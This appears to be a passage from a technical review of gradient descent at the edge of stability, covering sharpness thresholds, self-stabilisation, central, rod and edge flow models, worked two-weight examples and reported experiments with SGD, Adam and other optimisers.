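On a quadratic loss, the errors along different eigenvectors of the Hessian evolve separately. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction of curvature a by 1 − ηa, and the flow multiplies it by e^(−ηa) over the same time, as in the single-weight example earlier.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each gradient descent step multiplies the errors in these two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. At η = 0.11, the factors are −1.2 and 0.89. The error in the steep direction now changes sign and grows by 20 per cent at every step, while the error in the shallow direction still shrinks. The curvature of 20 is below the threshold 2/η at the first step size, where the threshold is about 22, and above it at the second, where it is about 18.

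The flow's factor is below 1 for every positive a, so a sharp minimum attracts the flow more strongly than a flat one. In the two-weight model, the flow from (3, 0) ends at (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.22. With η = 0.25, each step of gradient descent near that point multiplies the error by about −1.3, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 0.2 in twenty steps. Gradient descent can converge to this minimum only if it lands exactly on it or on a thin set of points leading into it. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that, from almost every start, gradient descent can converge only to points whose sharpness is at most 2/η.

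Momentum changes the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η for the heavy-ball method and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov's variant, where β is the momentum coefficient. For β = 0.9, these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η. Cohen and colleagues tested both methods, and in each case the sharpness rose to the predicted value and levelled off.

### What happens at the threshold

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges when the sharpness exceeds the threshold. In one of Cohen and colleagues' networks, trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction. The oscillation grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked. Then the loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed near 200.

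Cohen and colleagues replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation at various moments and continued training. Before the sharpness reached the threshold, the approximation predicted the loss curve well. After that, the approximate run diverged quickly, so the higher-order terms of the loss must be what keeps training going. In another experiment, they reduced η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300, which shows that training tends to increase the sharpness and that the step size limits how far it rises.

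To see why the cap is 2/η even far from any minimum, suppose the weights bounce between two points, so that each step undoes the one before. If the gradient is g at one point, it is −g at the other, so it changes by −2g over a step of −ηg. That change also equals −ηH̄g, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along the step. Hence H̄g = (2/η)g, and the average curvature in the direction of the step is exactly 2/η. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, so it is usually somewhat higher.

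A small transformer behaves this way. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained a one-block transformer with two heads and width 32 to predict sequences from a Markov chain, using full-batch gradient descent with 56 step sizes η between 0.02 and 4. In the 26 runs examined most closely, the sharpness was 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, and two to six Hessian eigenvalues exceeded that threshold at once. But the average curvature along the step equalled 2/η to within 0.2 per cent in every run. With step sizes below 0.05, the fluctuations in the loss reversed at almost every step. With larger step sizes, they became bigger and less regular.

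Ordinary gradient flow does not oscillate this way. Regis and Chewi tested three networks, including a vision transformer, and found that flows with an added term for the oscillation stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than ordinary flow did.

### Two weights with a large step

Gradient descent on the two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² is simple enough to compute by hand. If it starts at (3, 0) with η = 0.25, the initial sharpness is 9.11, which is above the stability threshold 2/η = 8, so gradient descent is unstable from its first step.

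Each gradient descent step replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru, where r = uv − 1. This multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r².

| Step | u | v | uv − 1 | Loss | u² − v² | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 | 9.00 | 9.11 |
| 1 | 3.000 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 0.781 | 8.44 | 10.26 |
| 2 | 2.766 | −0.188 | −1.519 | 1.153 | 7.61 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 2.694 | 0.862 | 1.324 | 0.876 | 6.52 | 8.89 |
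| 4 | 2.409 | −0.029 | −1.071 | 0.573 | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| 5 | 2.401 | 0.615 | 0.478 | 0.114 | 5.39 | 6.40 |
| 6 | 2.328 | 0.329 | −0.235 | 0.028 | 5.31 | 5.47 |
| 7 | 2.347 | 0.465 | 0.092 | 0.004 | 5.29 | 5.76 |
| Limit | 2.339 | 0.428 | 0 | 0 | 5.29 | 5.65 |

The loss more than doubles in the first two steps, and the error changes sign at every step. Meanwhile u² − v² shrinks, fastest when the error is largest, which moves the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. From step 4 on, the sharpness stays below 8. Each step then multiplies the error by about −0.4, and the run converges to (2.34, 0.43).

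With η = 0.01, the error falls smoothly to one per cent of its starting value in about 50 steps, and u² − v² barely changes. The next table adds several other step sizes from the same starting point.

| Step size | 2/η | Endpoint (u, v) | Final u² − v² | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | – | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.00 | 9.22 |
| 0.01 | 200 | (3.02, 0.33) | 8.99 | 9.21 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (3.00, 0.33) | 8.91 | 9.13 |
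| 0.2 | 10 | (2.87, 0.35) | 8.14 | 8.38 |
| 0.25 | 8 | (2.34, 0.43) | 5.29 | 5.65 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | (1.45, 0.69) | 1.62 | 2.58 |
| 0.35 | 5.7 | (0.62, 1.61) | −2.22 | 2.99 |

The flow's endpoint stops being stable for gradient descent at η = 0.217, but gradient descent can end elsewhere at smaller step sizes. At η = 0.2, it could settle at the flow's endpoint, but it bounces several times on the way and ends at a flatter point. Above 0.217, gradient descent's endpoint changes quickly as η increases. At η = 0.35, v ends larger than u, which is impossible under the flow from this start because u² − v² stays at 9.

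The final sharpness in these runs is often well below 2/η, whereas in real networks it stays close to 2/η. The two-weight loss has no mechanism that raises the sharpness again. Along the flow from (3, 0), the sharpness rises only from 9.11 to 9.22, so a run that bounces into a flatter region converges there.

Very large steps also make the endpoint hard to predict. With η = 0.35, runs started at (3, 0), (3.1, 0) and (3.2, 0) end with a sharpness of 2.99, 3.48 and 2.05. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) proves that near the largest step that still converges, this kind of loss has a fractal structure, and the minimum reached depends sensitively on the start. In that regime gradient descent has no simple bias toward balanced weights, small weights or flat minima, so only moderately large steps reliably find flatter minima.

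### Flatter minima that compute the same function

Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, prove the moderate case for a linear network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. The output is the inner product of two weight vectors a and b, and the flow conserves aᵢ² − bᵢ² for each hidden unit i. Each step of gradient descent multiplies all of these quantities by 1 − η²r², so its endpoint is strictly more balanced and strictly flatter than the flow's. The imbalance reaches zero only if ηr is exactly 1 or −1 at some step. For the starting point (3, 0), the theorem covers step sizes up to 0.217, the value at which the flow's endpoint becomes unstable.

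When ηr is small, the final imbalance is about its starting value times exp(−η²Σr²), where the sum runs over all steps. A run that keeps a large error for longer therefore ends at a flatter solution. In the table, the run with η = 0.1 removes 90 per cent of its error in the first step and keeps almost all of its imbalance, while the run with η = 0.2 overshoots repeatedly and loses about a tenth of its imbalance. Beneventano and Woodworth describe this as a trade-off between fast convergence and regularisation, and warn against using gradient flow to approximate gradient descent at moderate or large step sizes.

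Every minimum in the table has uv = 1, so the network computes the same function whichever one training reaches. Whenever the data determine the function, different endpoints are different parametrisations of it. This also holds for the merged linear attention layer trained on the population loss, whose global minima all compute the same predictor. For that model, a theorem about gradient flow gives the right function for any step size at which gradient descent converges to a global minimum, even if it gives the wrong weights.

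### Endpoints that compute different functions

When many functions fit the data, the minimum that training reaches determines which function the model learns. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this for diagonal linear networks with two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each coefficient kᵢ and more features than training examples. Training starts with every uᵢ equal to the same positive number and every vᵢ equal to zero.

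Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to kᵢ. As in the two-weight model, one step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ², but now each coefficient has its own factor. Even and colleagues prove that if gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, the flow would reach the same fit, up to a small correction, from a different and usually smaller start. This "effective initialisation" has the same imbalances as the weights at the end of gradient descent. In the two-weight example, gradient descent from (3, 0) with η = 0.25 ends exactly where the flow from (2.30, 0) would end.

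With a single product, this only moves the endpoint along the valley, but with many products it changes the implicit bias. From a small, uniform initialisation, the flow nearly minimises the ℓ₁ norm and so favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. If the effective initialisation is smaller for some coefficients than for others, those coefficients take longer to grow, and the flow in effect penalises them more.

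In full-batch gradient descent, large steps shrink the effective start most for the few features that matter. All the coefficients are zero at the start, and if the inputs are random, the gradient is approximately minus the true coefficients, so it is largest for those features. Even and colleagues tested this with 20 examples, 30 features and 3 nonzero coefficients. As the step size grew, full-batch gradient descent recovered the sparse solution less and less well. The effect became extreme just below the step size at which training diverges, where the important coefficients oscillated and drifted towards zero until the run reached a region flat enough to converge in. With minibatches, larger steps helped, because the noise spreads the shrinkage evenly over the features.

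Flatness therefore does not always help. In the two-weight model, a flatter minimum also has smaller weights, because the sharpness at a minimum is u² + v², the squared norm of the weights. This identity fails when features have different sizes. Matveev and colleagues show that flatness and small weights can then conflict, using a model that predicts Σ wᵢ²xᵢ and trains on a single example. At a perfect fit, the squared norm is Σ wᵢ² and the sharpness is 4Σ xᵢ²wᵢ². A large feature needs only a small coefficient to fit the example, but it adds a lot of curvature.

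Suppose the example is x = (2, 1) with target 3, and the true rule is the sum of the two features.

| Perfect fit | Coefficients (w₁², w₂²) | Squared norm | Sharpness | Stable for η below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest norm | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 24 | 0.083 |
| True rule | (1, 1) | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Lowest sharpness | (0, 3) | 3 | 12 | 0.167 |

All three fit the example, but for a new input (1, 2) they predict 1.5, 3 and 6. The flow from small equal weights ends close to the smallest-norm fit. A step just below 0.1 makes that fit unstable, and the smallest-norm fit that remains stable is almost exactly the true rule. Larger steps make the true rule unstable too. Real runs may not stop exactly at the edge of the stable region, but this case shows how an intermediate step can give the best predictions. Matveev and colleagues prove that, for this kind of model, neither the fit with the smallest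 norm nor the one with the lowest sharpness minimises the expected error in general.

They then looked for the same conflict in full-batch training of fully connected networks, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. All runs of a given network started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss. The results changed abruptly at a critical step size of about 2 divided by the largest sharpness along the flow's path to that loss. Below it, the final norm and sharpness were almost the same for every step size and matched the flow's. Above it, the final sharpness fell roughly as 2/η, where η is the step size, while the weight norm rose. The norm grew steadily during training, so the oscillation does not explain the increase.

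The critical step depends on the stopping loss. If training stops earlier, before the flow has become so sharp, larger steps are equivalent to the flow. Even below the critical step, the weights sometimes strayed noticeably from the flow's path, so runs can leave that path and still end with about the same norm and sharpness. This is somewhat reassuring about Cohen and colleagues' transformer, although equal norm and sharpness do not guarantee the same function.

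The smallest-norm solutions never had the lowest test error. In some settings, such as a fully connected network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits with squared loss, the error was lowest at an intermediate step size. In others it kept falling as the step size grew. A theorem about the norm that gradient flow minimises therefore describes a solution that practitioners would usually not choose.

Other measurements also suggest that large steps change what networks learn. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that networks trained with larger steps had neural tangent kernels better aligned with the labels. When the experimenters switched a run at the edge of stability to gradient flow, its alignment fell below that of the uninterrupted run. Mohtashami and colleagues constructed losses with a sharp minimum that only large steps escape, and looked for such an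 escape in a neural network. They found weights from which small steps would converge to a nearby minimum, while gradient descent with a large step size left that minimum and converged to another.

### When the sharpness rises at all

Everything above depends on the flow's sharpness rising above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues called this rise "progressive sharpening" but did not know its cause. By the chain rule, the sharpness S changes along the flow at the rate −∇L · ∇S, so it rises whenever the direction that reduces the loss also increases the curvature. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links this condition to the way a network's internal representations change during training.

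In the two-weight model, the sharpness can rise or fall during training. It rises from about 1 to 2 when the weights start at (0.1, 0.05), and falls from 26 to 2 when they start at (3, 3). For a target y and conserved imbalance d, the formulas in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) give a final sharpness of √(d² + 4y²), where y comes from the data and d from the starting weights. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) similarly finds, in a larger solvable model, that the sharpness tends to rise from small starting weights and fall from large ones, and that training itself may have no built-in bias toward flat or sharp solutions.

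Harder data lead to more sharpening. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network by gradient flow to fit polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5, and the sharpness grew by factors of 1.2, 3.2 and 63.5. It also grew more in deeper networks and with more training examples, and less in wider networks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) bounds the sharpness at the flow's endpoint for a simple linear model, using a measure of the data set's difficulty.

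With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again late in training because the curvature of the loss with respect to a class score is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of that class, and this goes to zero as the network becomes confident. The same factor can also raise the sharpness. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for a step size η of at least 0.9 and starting weights in a narrow range, the sharpness rises at every step until it exceeds 2/η. Meanwhile, some predictions move closer to the decision boundary, where p(1 − p) is largest.

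Lee and Lee (2026) give the most systematic study of when sharpening occurs, in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with batches of 4,096 images, 200,000 steps per run and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. They repeated this with ten variants of SGD and momentum. To compare the variants, they multiplied each learning rate by the factor by which momentum speeds up the flow.

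On this common scale, the final sharpness of the ten variants followed almost the same curve up to the edge of stability. At the lowest learning rates, the sharpness ended below its starting value and the loss hardly changed. At intermediate rates, the sharpness rose and the loss fell quickly. At high rates, the sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depended on the kind of momentum. All three architectures showed this sequence, each with its own curve.

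Every run had the same number of steps, so runs with lower learning rates covered less flow time. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a run without momentum covers only 0.02 units. The initial fall in sharpness is therefore best understood as the early part of the flow, and the runs coincided when Lee and Lee plotted them against flow time. They also found that when the learning rate is high enough to put the threshold below the starting sharpness, the sharpness falls to the threshold instead of rising to it.

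Lee and Lee also measured when the flow stops being a good approximation, using half the relative change in the gradient over one step. For plain gradient descent in a direction of curvature λ, this number is ηλ/2, which reaches 1 at the stability threshold. They regard the flow as inaccurate once the number exceeds about 0.01, well before that threshold. This is a much stricter criterion than Cohen and colleagues' distance between paths, because it measures the error of a single step, which a stable run can correct later. By either measure, the flow is most accurate early in training, and it stays accurate for less time when the step size is larger.

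## Continuous models that include the oscillations

Gradient flow cannot jump back and forth across a valley of the loss, so since 2024 researchers have built continuous models that follow the centre of the oscillation and treat its size as a separate quantity. These models rely on the oscillation pushing the weights towards a flatter part of the valley, which does not happen with a quadratic loss.

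### How bouncing lowers the sharpness

Suppose the weights alternate between θ̄ + ae and θ̄ − ae. Here θ̄ is the centre, a is half the length of a jump, and e is the direction of largest curvature, the unit eigenvector that belongs to the sharpness S. A Taylor expansion gives the gradient at the two ends:

∇L(θ̄ ± ae) ≈ ∇L ± aSe + (a²/2)∇S

Everything on the right is evaluated at θ̄. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss. Over two successive steps the terms ±aSe cancel and the others add, so the centre moves as

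dθ̄/dt = −∇L − (a²/2)∇S

The oscillation adds a force that lowers the sharpness and grows with the square of the jump. The effect is like that of a valley whose walls get steeper towards one end. At a fixed distance from the valley floor, the walls are higher at the steep end, so a ball released on either wall rolls partly towards the gentle end.

Damian, Nichani and Lee derived the resulting feedback loop in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). For a single steep direction, Regis and Chewi write it in a form equivalent to

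da/dt = (S − 2/η)a

dS/dt = P − (a²/2)‖∇S‖²

where P = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which plain gradient flow would raise the sharpness. Once S passes 2/η, the jumps grow, and the force grows with them until it pushes S back below 2/η. The jumps then shrink, the force fades, and S rises again. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, observed this in a small vision transformer trained with η = 0.01. Its sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and similar cycles continued for the rest of training.

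In these equations, S − 2/η must average to zero over one cycle because a returns to its starting value, and a² must average to 2P/‖∇S‖² because S also returns to its starting value. In a fully connected network trained by gradient descent, Regis and Chewi found that the average of a² matched this value to within 0.3 per cent. The cycles fit the equations less well. They spiralled inwards, decaying by a little over one per cent per step, and lasted about one and a half times as long as predicted.

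The force has the predicted size in the two-weight model. Gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r² at each step, and at the threshold a jump of half-length a corresponds to r² = 2a²/η, so u² − v² shrinks by a fraction 2ηa² per step. Inserting this loss's ∇S into the equation for the centre gives the same rate.

### Central flow

The central flow of Cohen, Damian and colleagues replaces a² with its average over the cycle, written σ². While S is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the model is gradient flow. At the threshold, if P is positive, it becomes

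dθ̄/dt = −∇L − (σ²/2)∇S, with σ² = 2P/‖∇S‖²

This choice of σ² removes exactly the part of −∇L that would raise the sharpness. For example, if −∇L = (4, 3) and ∇S = (2, 0), then P = 8 and σ² = 4. The force is (−4, 0), so the centre moves with velocity (0, 3), and the loss there falls at rate 9, compared with 25 under gradient flow. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to weights with sharpness at most 2/η, and it moves along the boundary of that region when it would otherwise leave. If P turns negative, σ² returns to zero and the flow moves back into the interior.

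The loss at the centre of the oscillations never rises, even when the measured training loss does. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η on average because the weights bounce between the valley walls. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore call the loss along the central flow a hidden measure of progress.

When several directions are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². It describes how strongly the weights oscillate in each direction and how these oscillations are correlated. Σ must have no negative eigenvalues, must contain oscillation only in directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and must keep each of these curvatures from rising further. Finding Σ requires solving a small optimisation problem at every moment. Regis and Chewi show that the solution is the Σ for which the centre moves most slowly.

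Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the central flow informally. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier looks for a limit in which it becomes exact. Berthier keeps η fixed, because the sharpness would never reach 2/η if η went to zero, and writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley and h is a gentle slope along its floor. As ε shrinks, three time scales separate. The oscillation changes sign at every step, the feedback loop takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the last two are about 100 and 10,000 steps. The fluctuations shrink like √ε, so only the central flow remains in the limit.

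Berthier matches terms of each order in ε without bounding the remainder, and calls the results conjectures. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays within the sharpness limit, which can fail in artificial cases. For example, with the loss ½yx² − εy, the sharpness y rises steadily and each step multiplies x by 1 − ηy. By the time y reaches 2/η, x has become extremely small, and it must grow back before it can push y down. In exact arithmetic, a run that starts near y = 0 with a small x gets to about y = 4.6/η before x regains its starting size. Berthier's main example avoids this delay because it includes an extra term, −εx, that keeps disturbing x.

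### Rod flow and edge flow

Central flow averages out the feedback loop, so it cannot capture the sharpness overshooting and falling back. Two later models treat the size of the oscillation as a variable with its own equation.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive weight vectors as the ends of a rod, described by their midpoint θ̄ = ½(θₖ + θₖ₊₁) and half-difference δ = ½(θₖ − θₖ₊₁). If g₊ and g₋ are the gradients at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ, each step of gradient descent moves the midpoint by exactly −(η/2)(g₊ + g₋). The half-difference flips sign at the threshold, but the matrix δδᵀ does not, and its update can also be written exactly. The approximation is to replace these updates with differential equations.

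That first version had a flaw. On a straight slope, nothing oscillates, but consecutive weights still differ, so the model counts ordinary progress as oscillation. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, pointed out that it therefore misses the onset of self-stabilisation. Regis and Chewi corrected it in November 2026, in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*. In flow time, the corrected equations are

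dθ̄/dt = −½(g₊ + g₋)

dδ/dt = ½(g₊ − g₋) − (2/η)δ

Where the slope is constant, the gradients g₊ and g₋ are equal, so δ decays to zero. In a curved valley, ½(g₊ − g₋) is about Hδ, so δ grows in directions with curvature above 2/η and shrinks in the others.

A one-weight loss with a quartic term shows how such growth can stop. Let L = (11/2)w² − ¼w⁴ and η = 0.2. The curvature at w = 0 is 11, above the limit of 2/η = 10, so gradient descent cannot settle there. At w = 1 the gradient is 10, so a step of −2 takes the weight to w = −1, and the next step takes it back. In rod flow this cycle is the stable fixed point with θ̄ = 0 and δ = 1. The centre stays at 0, and the growth stops because wider jumps reach points where the loss is less curved.

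Marion's edge flow has the same equation for the centre, but splits the oscillation into a length a and a direction e. The direction turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the length obeys da/dt = (S − 2/η)a. The step size enters only through the threshold 2/η. If a starts at exactly zero, it stays there, and edge flow reduces to gradient flow.

The oscillation therefore needs a seed, which rounding errors provide in real runs. During the stable phase, each step of gradient descent shrinks the oscillation. In Regis and Chewi's experiments, it stopped shrinking at about 10⁻⁸, the level of rounding noise in single-precision arithmetic. With double precision, this floor was about eight orders of magnitude lower and self-stabilisation began later, although the sharpness eventually settled at the same level. Without an artificial floor, the oscillations in the continuous models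 shrank by more than fifty orders of magnitude and came back too late. Marion also raises the seed deliberately, which speeds up self-stabilisation and is one of two remedies Marion proposes for the spikes in the loss at the onset.

### One function behind the models

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, introduced the edge coupling, a function of two weight vectors:

A(θ, θ′) = L(θ) + L(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

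The derivative of A with respect to θ is zero exactly when θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), meaning θ′ is one gradient descent step from θ. If the derivative with respect to θ′ is also zero, a step from θ′ leads back to θ. The critical points of A are therefore the fixed points of gradient descent and its cycles of length two.

Litman also proves an exact formula for the loss. Let d be a step and c a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss changes by −½‖d‖²(2/η − c). Adding this up over a run gives

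average of c = 2/η − 2(total fall in loss)/(sum of ‖d‖²)

where the average weights each step by its squared length. A run that travels far back and forth while its loss falls little must therefore have an average curvature near 2/η.

In the two-weight run from (3, 0) with η = 0.25, for example, the loss falls by 0.5 and the squared steps sum to about 4.0, so the average curvature is about 7.75, close to the limit of 8. The run still ends at a minimum with a sharpness of 5.65, because the formula constrains only the path. The formula also does not show that every run must reach the threshold. Its limiting version requires the sum of squared steps to grow without bound, so the weights must keep moving. With very small steps, that sum is only about η times the fall in the loss, and the average curvature can be far below 2/η.

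Regis and Chewi derive both rod flow and central flow from this function. Written in terms of the centre and the half-difference, and divided by two, it is

Ψ = ½[L(θ̄ + δ) + L(θ̄ − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

Moving θ̄ down the gradient of Ψ and δ up it gives exactly the two corrected equations of rod flow. For central flow, they approximate the loss around θ̄ by a quadratic, replace δδᵀ with a general covariance matrix Σ, and choose Σ to maximize Ψ. If every curvature is below 2/η, the maximum is at Σ = 0. If some curvatures equal 2/η and none exceed it, any oscillation in those directions gives the same maximum. If any curvature exceeds 2/η, Ψ has no maximum. This reproduces the sharpness limit that Cohen, Damian and colleagues had imposed because they observed it. Requiring these conditions to persist over time then selects a particular Σ.

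The two models average over different time scales, with rod flow smoothing out only the sign flips and central flow also smoothing out the feedback loop. Rod flow needs only one vector δ even when several directions are at the threshold, because the rod turns over time. In a fully connected network with two such directions, Regis and Chewi averaged δδᵀ over increasingly long windows and compared the result with central flow's Σ. The normalised distance between them, which is near one for very different matrices, fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps. In similar runs with six optimisers, including heavy ball, Adam and AdamW, the distance ended between 0.05 and 0.17.

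### Momentum and adaptive step sizes

When heavy-ball momentum multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β, as it does in Adam, the sharpness threshold is (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β), or 38/η for β = 0.9.

In RMSProp and Adam, squaring removes the sign flips from s, the running average of squared gradients, so s changes smoothly and the models describe it with an ordinary differential equation. The relevant sharpness is that of the Hessian rescaled by the denominators √s. Oscillation relieves excess sharpness by pushing the weights towards flatter regions, as in plain gradient descent. It also increases the squared gradients and therefore s, which shortens the effective steps and raises the curvature at which the optimiser remains stable. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* describes this second effect as a feedback that plain gradient descent lacks.

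AdamW's weight decay ζ multiplies the threshold by 1 − ηζ/2. Even strong decay, with ζ = 10 and η = 0.00001, lowers it by only 0.005 per cent. Weight decay affects such a run mainly by pulling the weights toward zero, and in Regis and Chewi's runs it delayed reaching the threshold.

### Tests against real runs

Regis and Chewi's November paper has the broadest comparison. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer with three layers and eight heads on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full batches and squared error. The networks had between about 31,000 and 157,000 weights. They trained each network separately with gradient descent, RMSProp, heavy ball, Nesterov momentum, Adam and AdamW. Each continuous model started from the optimiser's weights about 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the threshold and ran until 3,000 steps after it.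 For the transformer, these figures were about 500 and 1,500 steps. Regis and Chewi measured the distance from the continuous model's centre to the midpoint of the real weights, and compared it with the distance from the optimiser's small-step flow to the same midpoint.

| Optimiser and loss | Network | Rod flow | Central flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, squared error | All three | More than 10 times closer | More than 10 times closer |
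| Adam, squared error | Fully connected, vision transformer | 20 to 30 times closer | 20 to 30 times closer |
| Adam, squared error | Convolutional | About 6 times closer | About 6 times closer |
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | Fully connected | 20 times closer | About twice as close |
| RMSProp, cross-entropy | Fully connected | More than 50 times closer | More than 50 times closer |

For gradient descent on the fully connected and convolutional networks, rod flow was three to four times closer than the next-best model. On the vision transformer, all the models, including edge flow, were within a factor of two of one another, and central flow did slightly better than the rest. Marion's own test, on a vision transformer with η = 0.02, reproduced the loss spikes and the swings in sharpness at the onset, with small discrepancies that Marion attributes to discretisation. Cohen, Damian and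 colleagues also tried the modified flow of Barrett and Dherin, which improved slightly on gradient flow before the threshold and failed after it.

The errors grow as more directions become unstable. In a longer run of the fully connected network, the distances of rod flow and central flow from gradient descent rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, and doubled when a third did. Both flows were still more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was.

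The advantage over the small-step flow was smaller with Adam than with gradient descent on the fully connected and convolutional networks. This may be because all the models assume an oscillation that repeats every two steps. Regis and Chewi found that nearly all of the oscillation's power was close to this frequency for gradient descent, RMSProp and heavy ball, but less than half was for Adam. Cohen, Damian and colleagues add that central flow is less accurate at large learning rates and with cross-entropy, and that it may not suit ReLU networks.

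The tests leave out the early part of training, when the transformer in the 2021 experiments of Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had already drifted from gradient flow. Below the threshold, central flow is identical to gradient flow, and rod flow and edge flow are nearly identical to it, so all three would miss this drift.

No one has proved a bound on the distance between any of these models and gradient descent on a neural network. Litman's identities and the update of the midpoint are exact, but only experiments support the accuracy of the differential equations. The models also apply only to full-batch training and take more computation than the training they describe. Central flow needs the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, third derivatives of the loss and the solution of an optimisation problem at every step. Regis and Chewi had to rewrite the transformer's normalisation layers to make this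 possible. Edge flow needs the least computation, with two gradients and one Hessian-vector product per step. At its coarsest setting, this is about three times the computation of a gradient descent step.

### Which weights the models reach

In these models the endpoint depends on the step size η, through the sharpness limit 2/η, as well as on the starting weights and the data. Central flow follows the same path as gradient flow until the sharpness first exceeds this limit, and then the paths separate. If the sharpness never exceeds it, both reach the same endpoint, and theorems about gradient flow's endpoint still apply.

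Every minimum of the loss with a sharpness below 2/η remains a possible endpoint. Central flow excludes sharper minima, while rod flow keeps them as unstable fixed points, where even a tiny oscillation drives the weights away. Central flow can also stop at points where gradient flow would not. If the sharpness is 2/η and −∇L points directly towards higher sharpness, the force from the oscillations cancels −∇L. The centre then stops moving even though the gradient is not zero, and the actual weights keep oscillating around it. The run in Berthier's main example ends this way, with the sharpness at 2/η and the loss still decreasing beyond that limit.

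Rescaling the query and key weights of an attention head leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the sharpness. The force that central flow adds can therefore move the weights along directions in which the loss has no slope, so QᵀQ − KᵀK is no longer conserved. The weights at which two heads are identical still form an invariant manifold, because swapping the heads leaves all the Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged, so the force on each head is the same.

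Central flow can still predict the wrong endpoint when training is too short for the time scales to separate. With η = 0.218, the two-weight model has a sharpness limit of 9.17. From (3, 0), central flow reaches this limit just before the end and stops at a minimum with that sharpness. Gradient descent starts with an error of −1 across the valley, overshoots several times within its first ten steps, and ends at a minimum with a sharpness of about 7.7.

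## Measurements with the optimisers used in practice

Developers train large transformers on small random batches of text, usually with AdamW or Muon, and change the learning rate during the run. The models contain normalisation layers, and most recipes include weight decay. Each of these choices moves training away from gradient flow. Researchers have measured many of these effects, mostly in image classifiers and in language models with fewer than a billion weights.

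### Dependence on the initialisation scale

In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps u² − v² at its starting value, so large starting weights have a lasting effect on the endpoint. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much of such an effect remains after real training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 from starting weights at 25 scales between 0.1 and 2.5. They combined each scale with five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds, for 6,250 runs. Every run started with a learning rate of 0.001 and made 300 passes through the data.

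With plain SGD and batches of 128 images, average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training accuracy was at least 99.5 per cent at every scale, so the networks fitted the same data but generalised differently. The gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales was 26.5 percentage points for SGD, compared with 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon.

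A learning rate of 0.001 is normal for Adam but low for SGD, so Das and colleagues also tried other SGD recipes, using five of the 25 scales.

| Recipe | Gap, batches of 16 | Gap, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

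A standard training recipe for this task, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images, removed the gap and reached the highest accuracy, 94.2 per cent. The effect of the starting scale therefore depends on the whole recipe, and SGD can be as insensitive to it as Adam.

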